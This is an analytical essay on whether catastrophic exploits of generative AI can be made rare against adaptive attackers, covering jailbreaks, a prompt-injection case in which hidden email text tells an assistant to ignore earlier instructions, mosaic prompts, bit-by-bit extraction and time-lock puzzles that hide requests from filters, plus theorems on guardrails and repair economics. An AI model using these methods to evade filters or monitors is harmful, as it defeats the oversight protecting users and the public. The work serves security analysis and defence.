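# Can Engineering Make Catastrophic Exploits of Generative AI Rare When Attackers Adapt?

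## What would count as rare, and why adapting attackers matter

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code, images and other content on request, and many now also act for their users by reading email, editing files and running programs. Developers add safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop harmful use, but people still get around them. The result is usually trivial or embarrassing, though the same tricks could in principle extract help with a weapon or turn an AI agent against the company that runs it. Security researchers disagree about whether this risk will fall. Some expect better design, testing and policy to make catastrophic exploits exceedingly rare, as engineers and regulators have managed with other dangerous technologies. Others expect attackers to keep the risk from falling by studying each defence and adapting their tactics.

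Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "rare". A safeguard that fails once in 10,000 tries may be excellent or close to useless, depending on who is trying, how often, and what they can do with one success.

### How the systems work and how people attack them

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what should follow a given piece of text. Developers first train it on material such as books and web pages, then tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it answers questions in conversation and declines some of them. Programmers don't write its rules line by line. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) concludes from this that nobody can reliably predict what a model will do with new input, even input close to its training examples, and that the same input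 can produce different output on different tries.

The model only outputs text. To let it act, developers surround it with a program that Rescorla calls an agent wrapper. The wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of tools with descriptions. When the output contains a specially structured request for a tool, such as one to look up when Alice and Bob are free, the wrapper runs the tool and feeds the result back into the model without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply. A faulty output that would have been a bad answer in a chat window can therefore cause the wrapper to delete a file.

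Most of the literature is about two kinds of attack. One is the jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and looks for an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Jailbreaks can be surprisingly simple. Rescorla mentions researchers who got past a variety of models by writing the request in verse. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker who finds it can reuse it.

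In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the user is the victim. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) belong to Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses before others do. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, they describe an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore earlier instructions and show a malicious link, and the assistant shows it. The attack works because the model receives the user's instructions and the scammer's email as a single stream. Developers put delimiters between the parts, but these do not reliably stop the model from treating data as instructions. Prompt injection also happens outside the laboratory. Rescorla recounts that in 2025 a researcher found hidden text in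 18 scientific preprints telling any AI reviewer to be positive, though it is unclear how well the trick worked.

Providers use several layers of defense against all this. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, which changes its weights. Filters, often AI models themselves, check what goes in and what comes out. A provider can also watch accounts for suspicious patterns, slow them down or close them, and limit which tools an agent may use. Most of these defenses work only while the provider runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the filters, and retrain it not to refuse. Rescorla notes that uncensored versions of popular open-weight models are already widely available, and that nobody can withdraw a model once it is released.

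### When an exploit is catastrophic

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, provides a legal threshold. The text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of such a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

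The act also requires the model to have done one of three things: given expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Information does not count if anyone could get it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

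For judging exploits in general, the figures are more useful than the list of conduct. A gang that closely supervised an AI system through a two-billion-dollar hack would fall outside the cyberattack clause, which requires that no human was meaningfully in charge. It makes sense to keep the figures and drop that test. A catastrophic exploit is then a successful attack on or through an AI system that contributes materially to harm on this scale. The harm must also come from a single incident, so ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would not qualify, even though they would cost two billion dollars in total.

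An exploit is also different from the harm that may follow it. Jailbreaking a chatbot only produces text. For that text to lead to harm, it has to be correct and add something to what the person could already find, and the person has to act on it without failing or getting caught. Tests seldom measure these later steps. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a position paper on attacks against machine learning (ML), Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless. An attack success rate from such a test can greatly overstate the danger. The gap between exploit and harm is smaller for agents, since a prompt injection that triggers a tool call may do its damage within seconds.

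### Rare per attempt, per attacker or per year

The simplest measure is the chance p that a single attempt succeeds. A determined attacker makes many attempts, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one success in n of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a safeguard stops 99.99% of attempts (p = 1 in 10,000) and an attacker makes 20,000 attempts (n = 20,000), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.9999^20,000, or about 14%, so the attacker has about an 86% chance of getting through. A safeguard that let through a tenth as many attempts would lower that chance to 18%, but an attacker who made ten times as many attempts would raise it back to 86%.

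Most people care about the number of catastrophes per year worldwide. That equals the number of determined attackers each year, times the chance that each obtains an exploit, times the chance that an exploit ends in catastrophe. If 50 such attackers try each year, each with the 86% chance above, and one exploit in 1,000 leads to catastrophe, the result is 0.043 catastrophes a year, or about one every 23 years. The 50 and the 1 in 1,000 are invented for illustration, and the result depends on them as much as on the quality of the safeguard, so two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether catastrophe will be rare.

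There is decent evidence that simply repeating a harmful request makes a model more likely to answer it harmfully at least once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, repeating each request 10,000 times with no jailbreak. On a single try, with the model's most likely words, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries, it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repetition also changed how the models ranked on safety. Llama-3.1-8B looked no worse than Qwen2.5-7B on a single try, but answered more of the requests harmfully after thousands of tries.

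These figures need some care because an AI judge scored the answers, and its mistakes accumulate over 10,000 tries along with the model's. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, its errors alone would mark 63% of requests as broken. A footnote in the paper gets the same arithmetic wrong, giving a "probability" of 1 for a million daily queries with a one-in-a-million failure rate. The expected number of failures is 1, but the probability of at least one is about 63%.

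The models also ran without the outer layers of a safeguard stack. When requests are monitored, each additional harmful request raises the attacker's risk of being caught. If monitoring catches only 2% of harmful requests and a plot needs 200 of them, the chance of catching the plotter at least once is about 98%.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, and they fail when attempts are not. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every prompt works once in 10,000 tries, or that one prompt in 10,000 works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who repeats a single randomly chosen prompt will almost certainly get nothing, while one who tries 20,000 different prompts will probably find one that works and can then reuse it every time. With a universal jailbreak, the search may likewise be long, but the first success raises the odds of every later attempt.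 Similarly, monitoring that misses a phrasing once may miss it 200 times.

Attackers can also reuse each other's exploits. If 100 attackers each have a 1% chance of finding a jailbreak alone and keep their discoveries to themselves, on average one of them ends up with a working exploit. If they share, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds a jailbreak and all 100 get it, so the average rises to 63. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that hand-written jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums. But developers often patch a jailbreak soon after someone reports it, so the damage depends on how long attackers use it before the provider learns of it.

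### What a clean test record can show

Suppose testers make n attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 paper on drug safety, gives the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns that finding zero events does not prove a treatment harmless. Reviewers should also ask how thoroughly researchers looked for such events.

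So 30,000 clean attempts would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but the attacker in the example above would still have up to an 86% chance of success. To limit that attacker to a 1% chance over 20,000 attempts, p would have to be about 1 in 2 million, and demonstrating this would take some 6 million clean attempts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, improve on counting failures by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. These probabilities vary enormously between queries, and the chance of at least one failure across n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), so a few high-probability queries can account for most of the risk. The method takes the ten highest probabilities, rescales them so that extreme values should fall on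 a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extends the line. When it forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. This can help a developer predict the effect of a hundredfold increase in ordinary traffic.

But the extrapolation and the rule of three both assume that the trials in the test and the trials to come are drawn from the same pool. Unlike patients in a drug trial, jailbreakers study the system to find the one combination that makes it fail. Thirty thousand failed prompts are evidence about similar prompts, and an attacker who learns of them will write a different kind. Jones and colleagues test only attackers who do not adapt, and they concede that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model.

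Repairing most of a system's flaws can make accidents rare without making attacks rare. If ten flaws each cause a tenth of a system's accidental failures, repairing nine of them cuts those failures by 90%, because ordinary users behave as they did before. An attacker, however, will look for the tenth flaw. The repairs add the time and skill needed to find it, which may be a lot or very little and can't be estimated from failure rates among ordinary users. Unlike accidents, though, attacks may also stop because the attacker runs out of money, fears prosecution or picks an easier target.

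Rando and colleagues put the same distinction in terms of average-case and worst-case robustness. They accept that newer models may be harder to break on average, but judge that worst-case security had "barely improved" by early 2025. The worst case is also hard to measure. With image classifiers, researchers could limit how much an attack changed each pixel and have a computer search for the most damaging input within that limit. With language models, any text is a possible attack, and skilled humans still found better attacks than automated search did. A defender who runs every available automated attack may therefore still miss one that works.

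### The dispute

Nobody prominent on either side claims that today's models are unbreakable. Bullwinkel and colleagues had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and the last of their eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They quote the company Safe Superintelligence, which describes safety as a technical problem to be solved by engineering and scientific breakthroughs, but they consider it unrealistic to guarantee safety through technical advances alone. Citing earlier theoretical and experimental work, they argue that a long enough prompt can elicit any output that a model has some chance of producing. Refusal training makes such outputs harder to elicit, but not impossible.

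They propose making attacks cost more than they are worth, ideally a good deal more. One way is the break-fix cycle, in which a red team attacks, developers repair, and the red team attacks again, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models. Repairs can introduce new vulnerabilities, so they suggest that continual attack and defence may work better than a single round. Regulation can also help by forcing weak firms to adopt stronger practices and making attackers fear the consequences. In January 2025, they considered most models cheap to jailbreak.

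From this they are cautiously optimistic that prompt injection, like the buffer overflow, will persist but be largely contained by layers of defence and secure design. Rando and colleagues describe and dispute the views of other optimists, who think a well-built stack of safeguards may reduce failures enough even if no single layer is robust. Some of these optimists add that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images correctly, since certain outputs are unacceptable in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent.

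Rando and colleagues are pessimistic because a decade of work failed to solve even the toy version of the problem, which involved images, so another decade on a harder and vaguer version may not produce meaningful progress. Rescorla allows that jailbreaking may eventually become hard, but not in the near term, "if ever", and thinks well-funded attackers will turn to open-weight models anyway. He also cites the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a robust defence against prompt injection may be infeasible with current designs. Apostol Vassilev goes further and offers a theorem on the limits of guardrails.

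Rescorla and the Microsoft team give much the same practical advice: assume that the model will misbehave, and limit the damage. Their forecasts differ, and the Microsoft team bases its forecast more on an analogy with buffer overflows than on any measured trend. In a buffer overflow, a program writes an attacker's input past the end of the memory set aside for it, and the computer may end up running that input as code. Engineers made the attack less effective partly by marking regions of memory as data that the processor must not execute. Current language models have no equally firm boundary, because the delimiters around an email are part of the same input stream as the email.

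## Proofs about the limits of guardrails and repair

Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). His theorem, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, got more attention than most proofs do. In NIST's press release, he says that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Trade press coverage was blunter, such as Help Net Security's article *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

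The proof is short enough to check, and it establishes much less than the press release claims. The full claim, if proven, would support the pessimists.

### What Vassilev proved

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, writes Γ for the set of prompts that a company's AI usage policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". He argues that Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it. A checker, his general term for any guardrail, takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 if T is true and p proves it. His theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement that it will never accept, whatever proof it is given.

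The idea goes back to Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, about the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros. For a million random coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of flips itself. Chaitin showed that, beyond a certain length, a fixed set of rules can't prove this about any particular string. Applied to prompts, the argument runs as follows:

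1. Pick a whole number n. For a blocked prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. This is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of n bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so they can't account for an infinite set.
3. Write a program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs in order of length. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that some x needs a program longer than n bits, and then it outputs that x.
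4. This search program is short. The number n appears in it once and takes up about log₂ n bits, while the rest has a fixed length. If the fixed part were 50,000 bits and n were a million, the total would be about 50,020 bits.
5. Suppose the search succeeds. Then a program of 50,020 bits has just output x, even though the checker has verified that every program that outputs x is longer than a million bits. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds.
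6. The checker therefore accepts no proof of the statement for any blocked prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

So far this is Chaitin's theorem restricted to a particular set of strings. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and get the system to release harmful information.

### The missing step

That doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can work without that information. A filter should block a one-line request for a bomb recipe, which a short program can output, but it needn't block a page of random letters, which only long programs can output. The prompts in the proof are also, by definition, ones that the policy already blocks. The search program in step 3 runs through exactly those prompts, so if anything the proof assumes that a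 program can recognise them.

The theorem can't imply that every guardrail can be evaded, because it also holds for a guardrail that blocks every prompt, which nobody can evade. Γ is then the set of all prompts, all six steps hold, and the checker still can't prove how long the programs have to be.

Suppose a bank's assistant accepts only 500 approved questions, word for word. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, but an attacker has only 500 prompts to choose from, and the bank can test them all in advance. The example also shows that a finite set of rules doesn't have to leave gaps in an infinite set of prompts, because one rule can cover infinitely many of them.

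Choosing a different statement would not by itself rescue Vassilev's conclusion. When he introduces his notation, he gives the example "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable", where Π is the policy. Proving that some statement of this kind is true but unprovable would show that there is a forbidden prompt the checker can't recognise as forbidden, but his proof contains no such argument. Even if it did, a cautious guardrail could refuse whatever it couldn't clear, so the prompt would get through only if the guardrail let doubtful cases pass.

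Real models take prompts of limited length, so Vassilev adds a version of the theorem for finite sets and splits the proof into two cases. In one case, short programs output every blocked prompt, so the statement about length is false. He counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't accept this false statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify. The other case repeats the original proof and has the same gap.

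Nobody seems to have published a refutation. In the one direct reply in print, *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) accept Vassilev's conclusion for guardrails that never change. They restate it as a formula in which every static defence misses at least one attack, but a defence that blocks everything contradicts that formula. They disagree with Vassilev about whether real defences stay static.

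### What a perfect guard would need

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can produce any string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right answer about whether an output violates it. Under an undecidable policy, every guard therefore fails to block some forbidden output or fails to pass some permitted one. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that ever do anything harmful when run is not, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop.

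For an undecidable policy, any guard that blocks all the forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many harmless ones. A designer can therefore still choose never to let a forbidden output through, if they accept some over-refusal. The theorem doesn't establish how much over-refusal this would cause in practice. Amer and colleagues stress that they have no lower bound on the average error, and users may never encounter any of the infinitely many strings on which the guard is wrong. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a proof of much the same result, that no guardrail can catch all dangerous programs while blocking only those. It also includes the simpler point that a finite blacklist misses some dangerous programs.

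Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who approves programs written by an AI, but only on evidence that a machine can check. His example is a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for centuries. He proves that a gatekeeper who follows any rulebook of n bits and never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe program of about n bits.

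He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". An attacker can write awkward programs on purpose, but the gatekeeper can refuse them, or let them run and block the forbidden action when they attempt it. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that can see and stop every action can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions, which is the idea behind systems that limit an agent's permissions.

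### When the filter is weaker than the model

None of these theorems limits how long the guard can run. Real filters have to answer quickly, and they usually use much less computing power than the model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) construct an attack that exploits this difference.

Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996 as a way of sending messages to the future. The sender multiplies two large primes to get a number n, picks a number r, and uses as the solution

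r^(2^t) mod n,

that is, the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Anyone who knows only n has to start from r and square it t times. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The sender, who knows the primes, can first replace the enormous exponent 2^t with one smaller than n. If t is a billion and n has 2,048 bits, the solver needs a billion squarings and the sender about 4,000 multiplications. That there is no faster way for the solver is an assumption which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

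The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the attacker can have a small model write an innocent-looking prompt using these bits in place of the random ones. The target model recovers the bits from the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the target model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

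Ball and colleagues prove that *there exists* a model that this works on. They construct the model themselves, giving it a routine that decodes incoming prompts, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real. In 2016, thieves took more than 60 million dollars from smart contracts on the Ethereum network using a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. That is a fair point, but one example doesn't show how many contrived flaws never became real. The theorem is more relevant to a company that puts a filter around a model from a supplier it doesn't trust than to a provider that trained the model itself and has no reason to build in a decoder.

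Stronger versions also exist. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key, the attack defeats any filter that runs in a practical amount of time, even one more powerful than the model. But this requires the model to cooperate with the attacker. Filters that rewrite prompts also fail if the hidden message can survive the editing, as a good watermark would.

They show that any model has a counterpart whose harmful answers no efficient output filter can tell from the original's harmless ones. The harm depends on a puzzle that takes time exponential in the model's running time to solve. Someone who had asked for weapon instructions would face the same puzzle and get nothing usable, so the result has little bearing on jailbreaks. It applies better to advice whose consequences nobody can foresee, like their example of a cost-cutting plan that quietly excludes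 certain clients.

From these results they conclude that no filter working from outside a model can make it safe. This is a claim about filters in general, but it rests on models built to defeat them. Their main theorem also doesn't cover a filter as strong as the model. They ask why anyone with such a filter would bother with the untrusted model, but a provider might well pay for two models if an attacker has to fool both. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the filtering results in arguing that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use. But he acknowledges that the related theorems on verifying AI systems concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

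### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Instead of using a time-lock puzzle, an attacker facing an ordinary model can try the much simpler method of asking for the pieces of a harmful output separately. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this a mosaic prompt and gives the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of the functions in ransomware have ordinary uses, so a user can request them in unrelated conversations and combine them afterwards. A filter that judged every answer correctly would still let them all through. The exact guards of Amer and colleagues don't prevent this, because a policy on single outputs doesn't cover combinations.

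Glukhov and colleagues point out that the attack requires the user to know how the pieces fit together. A model that outputs single letters can in principle supply any text, but only to someone who already knows the text. Mosaic prompts help most when the attacker understands the overall design but lacks the components. A mediocre programmer fits that description better than a novice who wants a weapon, although the model may also explain the design.

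The same authors prove a limit on output filters. A user can tell the model to answer in a code that only the user can undo. If the filter must forbid any text that some user could decode into forbidden content, it has to forbid everything or nothing, because any harmless sentence might encode a forbidden one. This condition is very strict, and in practice a filter could refuse text it can't read. The theorem also covers only outputs, so a filter on inputs could still catch the request for a code.

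In the extreme case, the filter allows only two answers, say "yes" and "no", and the user extracts a forbidden document one bit at a time. The model must be able to hold the document fixed and convert it into bits reliably. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues thought GPT-4 would struggle to do this. A document of 5,000 characters, at eight bits each, would also take 40,000 requests. If monitoring flagged one in 10,000 of these, independently, the attacker would have about a 2% chance of finishing unnoticed. Glukhov and colleagues recommend user monitoring and access controls. Their theorem on codes assumes a filter that checks one output at a time. They did not study filters that combine several sources of information, though they expect mosaic prompts to be a problem for those too.

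### How far repair can get

Majumdar and Chavan also prove a theorem that supports the optimists. They describe a defence by the set of attacks it stops, which grows as testers find attacks and developers repair the defence to stop them. They assume that in every round of testing, testers find each unresolved attack with probability at least ε, whatever happened in earlier rounds. They also assume that developers repair the defence against every reported attack before the next round, and that no later update undoes a repair.

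An unresolved attack then survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so for N attacks

P(some attack survives t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t.

This holds even if the attacks aren't independent. Since (1 − ε)^t is at most e^(−εt), the chance that any attack is left drops to δ or below once t reaches ln(N/δ)/ε. With a million attacks, a 1% chance per round of finding each, and a 1% tolerance for any being left, t = ln(100,000,000)/0.01 = 1,842.07, so 1,843 rounds suffice. (Using (1 − ε)^t directly lowers this to 1,833.) At one round a day, that is about five years.

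In this formula, the number of rounds depends far more on the discovery rate, ε, than on the number of attacks. Increasing the number of attacks from a million to a trillion raises the result only to 3,224 rounds. With a million attacks, lowering ε from 1% to 0.01% raises it to 184,207 rounds, or about 500 years of daily testing.

A 1% chance is a much stronger assumption than it looks. If each of a million unresolved attacks has a 1% chance of turning up in a round, testers will find at least 10,000 in the first round on average. A team that finds one attack per round can't give every attack a better than one-in-a-million chance of being found in that round. Majumdar and Chavan analyze this case for random sampling. The expected wait to find all N attacks is N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) rounds, or about 14.4 million rounds for a million attacks.

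The defender fares far better when repairs generalise. If the million attacks fall into 1,000 families of 1,000, and discovering one attack leads to a repair for its whole family, the expected wait falls from 14.4 million rounds to about 7,500. It therefore matters a great deal whether developers fix the weakness behind a jailbreak or just block its wording.

ε also has to hold for the attack that testers are least likely to find. An adaptive attacker who knows what the red team tries will look elsewhere. If the team never tests some obscure language or file format, the discovery rate there is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Discovery rates can fall over time, but not too fast. Starting from round two, testers will eventually find a given attack if their chance of finding it in round t is 1/t, but if that chance is 1/t², there is a 50% probability that they never will.

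Testing can still succeed if half of the repairs fail, though it takes roughly twice as long. Updates that undo earlier repairs are a worse problem, and the Microsoft red team had already warned that fixing one weakness can introduce others. Suppose testers find and fix each open attack with probability 1% per round, while each update reopens each closed one with probability 0.1%. The share of open attacks then settles at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%, however long the testing goes on. Majumdar and Chavan suggest that developers keep a growing list of known attacks and check every update against all of them, together with a list of legitimate requests so that an update can't pass by blocking everything. This protects the repairs on the list, but a further argument is needed to show that whole families of attacks stay closed.

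Some discoveries also come from real attacks. These count towards the theorem like any other and help prevent a repeat, but the first victim has already been harmed. If an exploit contributes to mass casualties, a guarantee that it will be fixed afterwards is of little use.

### When the attack surface keeps growing

Developers keep adding tools, file types and longer inputs, and each addition makes new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan extend their result to an attack surface that grows without end. If each attack, once possible, has some fixed chance of being discovered per round, testers will eventually find it and developers will close it permanently. For any given input length, developers will also have closed all the attacks that fit within it by some finite date.

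Even if every attack is eventually closed, there may never be a moment when all of them are closed. For example, if an infinite list of attacks is available from the start and the defence closes one per round, in order, then each attack is eventually closed, but infinitely many are still open after every round. An attacker who uses an open exploit today loses nothing because it will stop working later.

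If the attack surface is finite but growing, the backlog of open attacks depends on how fast new attacks are added and how fast testers find them. If each round adds 100 new attacks and testers have a 1% chance of finding each open one, the backlog levels off at about 10,000. If the surface instead grows by 2% per round with the same discovery rate, about two thirds of all attacks are open at any time, even though each will eventually be closed. For the backlog to disappear, developers have to stop adding weaknesses or find them before release.

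### An exploit that exists and an exploit someone can find

Vassilev's practical advice is more modest than his headline claim. He wants red teams to search constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers to update guardrails against whatever they find, and operators to limit the damage and recover quickly when an exploit gets through. He notes that his proof gives no method for finding such prompts, and he thinks this leaves defenders room to make new exploits take more resources to find than attackers have. This advice doesn't depend on Gödel, and the coverage theorems of Majumdar and Chavan support it better because they give conditions under which searching and updating will work.

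A system can be secure even when everyone knows that an exploit exists. Every message encrypted with a 128-bit key has a key that opens it, but an attacker trying a trillion keys per second would need about five billion billion years on average to find it. Similarly, a proof that some prompt defeats a given guardrail would leave open how hard that prompt is to find. A teenager might find it in an afternoon, or a government might fail to find it in a decade. Of the theorems here, only those of Ball and colleagues establish that an attack takes little computation as well as that it exists, and they do so for models designed for the purpose.

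None of these proofs establishes a minimum amount of work for the attacker either. In cryptography, decades of failed attempts are evidence that there is no shortcut to finding a key. A wrong guess at a key also gives no hint about the right one, whereas a jailbreaker can see which parts of a partly successful prompt worked.

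## Models of what an attack costs and what it pays

Attackers may not pursue an exploit if finding it costs more than it returns. The Microsoft team and Vassilev both hope to make exploits too expensive for attackers. A system could meet this standard and still have many vulnerabilities.

An attack is worth trying if

p × G > C,

where p is the chance of success, G is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost. If an attack costs $10,000 and has a 5% chance of success, it only makes sense for someone who values success at more than $200,000. If the defender doubles the cost and halves the chance, that figure rises to $800,000.

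Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, applies this condition to criminals who want money. Their costs include finding victims, breaking in and turning access into cash. The condition would rule out no attacks if the gain were unlimited or the cost were zero, but Herley argues that neither is true of ordinary cybercrime. If spam cost nothing to send, for example, it would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

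### Why most weaknesses go unexploited

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, ask why most internet users come to so little harm. Most of the roughly two billion users at the time ignored most security advice, yet, according to estimates, fewer than 5% of users had their accounts hijacked each year.

Their answer is that a criminal who attacks millions of people at once earns only the average return. Suppose 1% of users have their dog's name as their bank password, 1% have a dog whose name a program can find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find. The attack then opens one account per million users. If 100 criminals try it, they all get into the same accounts and share the money. If each account holds $100, each criminal makes an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked. People who use their dog's name as a password avoid being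 robbed because too few others do the same to make the attack profitable.

A thief who gets into an account still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules" to receive the money and send it on by an irreversible route. Herley thinks the supply of mules limits this business more than the supply of stolen passwords does. He also cites an estimate that the owners of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned just $2.7 million from it.

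Attackers can also choose an easier target. Florêncio and Herley mention an elegant attack that let a thief use a European bank card without knowing its PIN. Criminals had little reason to use it because European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked that protection. Similarly, an attacker who finds one AI model too expensive to jailbreak can switch to a less protected one.

Good targets are hard to find when they are rare. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal needs one success in every 20 attacks, Herley calculates that the criminal must find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among the good targets than among everyone else. This is encouraging for defending against prompt injection, because most people's email assistants probably have access to little worth stealing, and a scammer can't easily tell which ones are exceptions.

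Florêncio and Herley's analysis is less encouraging for catastrophic exploits, because it excludes attackers who want revenge or fame, as well as "advanced persistent threats" (long-running intrusions, often by states). It also excludes anyone who is after one particular victim. Such an attacker will look for that victim's weakest point, however careful other users are. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, adds that targeting individual victims is profitable only when value is visible and concentrated in a few of them. The leading AI models fit that description, since someone who wants help with a weapon has only a handful of well-known models to choose from.

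### What a defender should spend

The standard model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A system has vulnerability v, the probability that an attack on it succeeds. L is the owner's loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z on security lowers the vulnerability from v to S(z, v), and the owner chooses z to maximise

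[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

The owner should therefore keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. Suppose the expected loss is $1 million and spending z dollars divides it by 1 + z/250,000. Spending $250,000 halves the expected loss, for a total cost of $750,000. Spending $500,000 cuts the expected loss to about $333,000 but raises the total to $833,000. The total is lowest when the owner spends $250,000 and accepts the remaining $500,000 of expected loss.

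Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad classes of the function S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), other researchers extended this "37% rule" to many more functions, while some found functions for which it fails. The best amount also doesn't always rise with vulnerability. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2007) explains that organisations may get a better return from protecting moderately vulnerable information than from protecting the most vulnerable.

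The Gordon–Loeb model fits catastrophic exploits poorly because it counts only the owner's loss. If a jailbreak contributes to a thousand deaths, the developer bears a small part of the harm, so the developer's best level of spending may be far too low for everyone else. The model also fixes the probability of an attack, so in it a strong defence does not deter attackers. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who responds to the defence and find that the defender's best investment is generally substantially higher than in Gordon–Loeb.

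### A race between two searches

Majumdar and Chavan also let the attacker respond. They use a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a choice and the attacker sees it before choosing. The defender pays for two capabilities. Discovery, at rate m, finds and fixes a weakness before anyone exploits it. Repair, at rate μ, closes an exploit that an attacker is already using.

The attacker then decides how much effort x to put into searching, and finds the weakness at rate rx. The attacker wins this race with probability rx/(rx + m) and earns g per day until the repair, which takes 1/μ days on average. With a cost of c per unit of effort, the expected profit is

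(g/μ) × rx/(rx + m) − cx.

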